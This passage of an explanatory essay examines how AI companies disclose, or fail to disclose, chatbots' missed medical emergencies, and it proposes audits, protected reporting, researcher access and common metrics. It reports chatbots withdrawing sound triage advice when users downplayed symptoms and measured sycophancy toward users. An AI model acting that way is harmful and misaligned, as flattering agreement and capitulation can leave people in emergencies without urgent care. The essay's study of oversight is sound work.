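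OpenAI commissioned, ran and published the comparison. The company doesn't report how many of the conversations were emergencies. If one in 100 was, only 35 of the 3,500 responses concerned an emergency, and those were split between the physicians and at least three models. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the panel knew which responses came from a model.

GPT-5.5 Instant probably makes fewer mistakes than the model it replaced, but it could still miss many emergencies. In Hua and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in about one in six cases that called for it. OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT five weeks after the June announcement and referred readers to the earlier results, but it did not update the 71 percent figure.

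### What other companies publish

Anthropic publishes rates of some kinds of bad behaviour in real conversations. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user. Users asked for personal guidance in about 6 percent of them, and 27 percent of those concerned health and wellness. A classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9 percent of the guidance conversations and in 18 percent of those where users pushed back.

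Some chatbots in Mittal and colleagues' simulations withdrew good triage advice when users played down their symptoms. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude does this when symptoms are urgent. It found that people ask Claude about infant care and medication doses, and wrote that Claude "appropriately acknowledges its limits" in such conversations, but didn't say how often. It plans to create evaluations for these high-stakes subjects.

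Microsoft's Copilot study didn't evaluate the chatbot's answers. Costa-Gomes and colleagues write that they "observe queries but not outcomes". They also don't state how closely their classifier agreed with the clinical scientists who checked it.

Google's replies to criticism of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, have been vaguer. After the company removed some health summaries, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that "the vast majority provide accurate information", which could mean 90 percent or 99.99 percent. The Tom's Guide article *'We work to make broad improvements'* quotes an older blog post in which Google claimed "a high bar for clinical factuality", also without giving a figure.

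Outsiders can check some of Google's claims because anyone can type a question into its search engine. Google has said that AI Overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that the Guardian found no such warning when users are first shown medical advice. Common Sense Media (2026), which assesses media and technology for families, found that Google's AI search features repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis. Both organizations did this without Google's logs, but they could not tell how often real users got a bad answer, because only Google could count that.

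None of these companies' publications gives a rate of missed emergencies.

### Why companies might publish selectively

A company that counts its missed emergencies creates evidence against itself. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant internal documents from the other. A memo estimating that the chatbot wrongly told 3,000 people a month to wait would help lawyers like those representing Scott Winters. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The safest course for a cautious legal department may be never to do the count, which is worse than withholding the result because then nobody can fix the problem.

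Competition also discourages openness. If one company reported that its chatbot missed one emergency per 10,000 health conversations and its rivals published nothing, worried users might switch to a more dangerous chatbot. Reiter writes that companies treat usage data and user feedback as commercially sensitive.

Even a company that publishes only true figures can mislead by choosing which ones to publish. If its staff track 20 measures and announce whichever has improved most since a convenient date, readers will see steady progress whether or not the chatbot is getting safer. The choice of measure can make a large difference. For an update to GPT-5, OpenAI reported 65 percent fewer unsatisfactory responses about mental health in real traffic, but experts who reviewed difficult conversations found a reduction of only 39 percent. A less candid company could have published only the larger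 figure, though OpenAI published both.

There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the 71 percent figure to hide something worse. But according to RTTNews, when OpenAI objected to the Mount Sinai test, it argued that the research may not fully represent real-world use. OpenAI holds the conversations that could show whether it does, but the figure it published four months later was about factual errors.

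Economists would expect more openness than this if customers knew that a company had a figure and could trust whatever it published. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that customers would then treat silence as bad news. The company with the best figure would publish it, the second-best would have to follow, and eventually only the worst would have anything to gain from silence. But customers don't know whether a company has counted missed emergencies, and they can't verify the count.

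One argument for trusting voluntary disclosure is that companies do publish unflattering numbers. OpenAI volunteered its estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Anthropic reported sycophancy in 38 percent of guidance conversations about spirituality. It also found that conversations about health and wellness had some of the highest rates of exchanges in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality or weaken their independence. The Decoder reported that at ChatGPT's scale, Anthropic's rates would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort reality.

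These examples show that companies do disclose some embarrassing findings. However, OpenAI published its mental health estimates alongside news of the 65 percent improvement, and Anthropic published its sycophancy rates alongside news of a model that had halved the problem in relationship advice. The timing may be innocent, since companies want to fix a fault before they announce it, but it suggests that the public is least likely to hear about faults that a company hasn't managed to fix.

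Companies also cite privacy, which is a good reason to withhold conversations but not totals from a large sample. OpenAI could have published its starting rate and its monitors' error rates without identifying anyone.

The objection I'd expect companies to press hardest is that punishing candour reduces it, and they would be right.

Suppose two companies' chatbots each miss 100 emergencies in a million conversations. One company's classifier finds 90 of these misses, and the other's finds 20. If both publish their counts, the company with the better classifier looks four and a half times as dangerous. If newspapers and regulators react to the raw counts, companies would have an incentive not to look for missed emergencies.

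### What happened with drugs and devices

Drug companies have faced the same incentives for much longer. In a 2016 review in *PLOS Medicine*, Su Golder and colleagues examined research comparing published and unpublished accounts of the same medical studies. A median of 46 percent of the published versions contained information on adverse events, compared with 95 percent of the unpublished ones. Companies aren't solely to blame, since journals limit the length of papers and academics also leave things out. But doctors who relied on the journals would have missed many of the harms.

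The failures of one heart device resemble the chatbot problem because they were rare and only the manufacturer could see the pattern. In 2002, Guidant discovered that one of its implantable defibrillator models could short-circuit, and changed the design. It kept selling units it had already made and did not warn doctors. Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with one of the older units, died in March 2005. Guidant told doctors about the fault that May, as *The New York Times* prepared to report it. In 2010 the company pleaded guilty to charges that included filing a misleading report with the FDA.

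Guidant had a legal duty to report and didn't, so a duty alone doesn't guarantee disclosure. But the duty did let prosecutors act against the company. They would mostly have no such duty to enforce if the developer of a general-purpose chatbot didn't disclose heart attacks that the chatbot had missed.

A regulator can also keep safety data from the public. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had let some manufacturers send reports to a database that doctors couldn't search. For 2016, that database held nearly 10,000 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the public one held 84. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports.

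These cases make it unwise to treat a company's silence about a rare harm as evidence that the harm is absent, though they don't prove that AI companies are withholding anything.

### Four ways to learn more

| Remedy | What it would reveal about missed emergencies | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting | How particular cases happened, and whether several chatbots share a fault | How common they are |
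| Independent audit | Whether the company's count is right, and what it measured but did not publish | Anything outside the auditor's brief |
| Researcher access to logs | Patterns that the company did not think to look for | Rare cases, if researchers see only large groups |
| Required common metrics | Rates that people can compare between companies and over time | Harms that don't fit the definitions |

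**Protected reporting.** In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes.

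Under a 2005 US law, hospitals and doctors can send analyses of errors to patient safety organisations, and lawyers generally can't obtain those analyses through discovery. The original medical records stay available to patients who sue. The law covers healthcare providers, so Congress would probably have to extend it before a chatbot developer could use it.

A version for chatbots could let OpenAI tell Google that its own model had mistaken a certain pattern of jaw pain for indigestion, without giving opposing lawyers the analysis. Users should still be able to get their own transcripts, or a company could withhold the evidence in a case like Winters's by reporting it. The system would also need to accept reports from individual employees, as NASA's does, because managers may prefer not to report.

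An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's monitors could answer most of the questions about the 71 percent figure in a few weeks. Clinicians working for the auditor could label a sample of flagged and unflagged responses and calculate the monitors' error rates. The auditor could also ask to see every other health measure OpenAI tracked over those two months, to check whether the published one was typical.

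*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits examine a company's safety decisions as well as its individual systems. It proposes a scale of assurance levels so that readers know what an audit can and can't conclude. That would be useful here, because "independently audited" might mean that the auditor labelled 5,000 conversations or only read the company's policies. The paper also calls for many more auditors and for oversight of them.

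**Researcher access.** Anthropic has published its own analyses, and in spring 2026 it also let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR each design a study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. The groups received only aggregated results. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not block findings for being inconvenient.

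None of the three looked at health advice, and researchers would struggle to find missed emergencies under the same arrangement. Health guidance made up about 1.6 percent of the conversations in Anthropic's own study, so a random sample of 250,000 would contain about 4,000. If one in 10,000 of those were a missed emergency, the sample would probably contain none. Researchers would need a much larger sample of conversations about urgent symptoms, and permission for clinicians to read some of them. Anthropic found even the pilot slow and expensive.

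**Common metrics.** A regulator could require every large developer to publish the same figures each quarter, for each model version:

- the estimated number of conversations in which a user described an emergency
- the share of those in which the chatbot did not direct the user to emergency care
- the share of other symptom conversations in which it sent the user to emergency care unnecessarily
- the sensitivity and specificity of the classifiers behind these estimates, with margins of error

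Fixed dates and definitions would stop companies from choosing the most flattering comparison. With the third figure, readers could see if a company had reduced its misses by sending everyone to hospital. With the fourth, the careful company in the earlier example would no longer look worse for detecting more of its misses. If an outside body tested both companies' classifiers on the same labelled conversations, it would find sensitivities of 90 and 20 percent, and adjusting each company's count for sensitivity would give about 100 missed emergencies for both.

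Companies would still do the counting, so an auditor would need to check the figures. The figures would also miss unexpected harms like the bromide poisoning, for which reports from users and doctors would remain the best source.

### Would the 2026 accords cover health harms?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems as risks, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it does not name bad health advice.

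The controls are also supposed to monitor models' "capabilities and alignment" after release. A company could decide that a chatbot that reassures people having heart attacks is badly aligned and ask its auditor to investigate, but the accord doesn't require it to. The auditors report to the board committee, so the public might never learn what they find. Winters, by contrast, has asked a court to order an audit specifically of OpenAI's consumer health products.

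The companies have promised to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the pledges.

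The Paris Call, a declaration that governments and AI companies signed on November 9, includes a commitment to share warnings. Its text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) refers to "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A cluster of missed heart attacks might fit the second phrase on a generous reading. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

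Under another clause, which could matter more for health, developers commit to disclose their models' "capabilities, limitations, and known risks". If OpenAI's staff knew that a model often judged severe asthma to be milder than it was, that would be a known risk on any ordinary reading. But the clause sets no format or deadline for disclosure, and it doesn't require companies to look for unknown risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, but Google did not, so the clause doesn't apply to AI Overviews.
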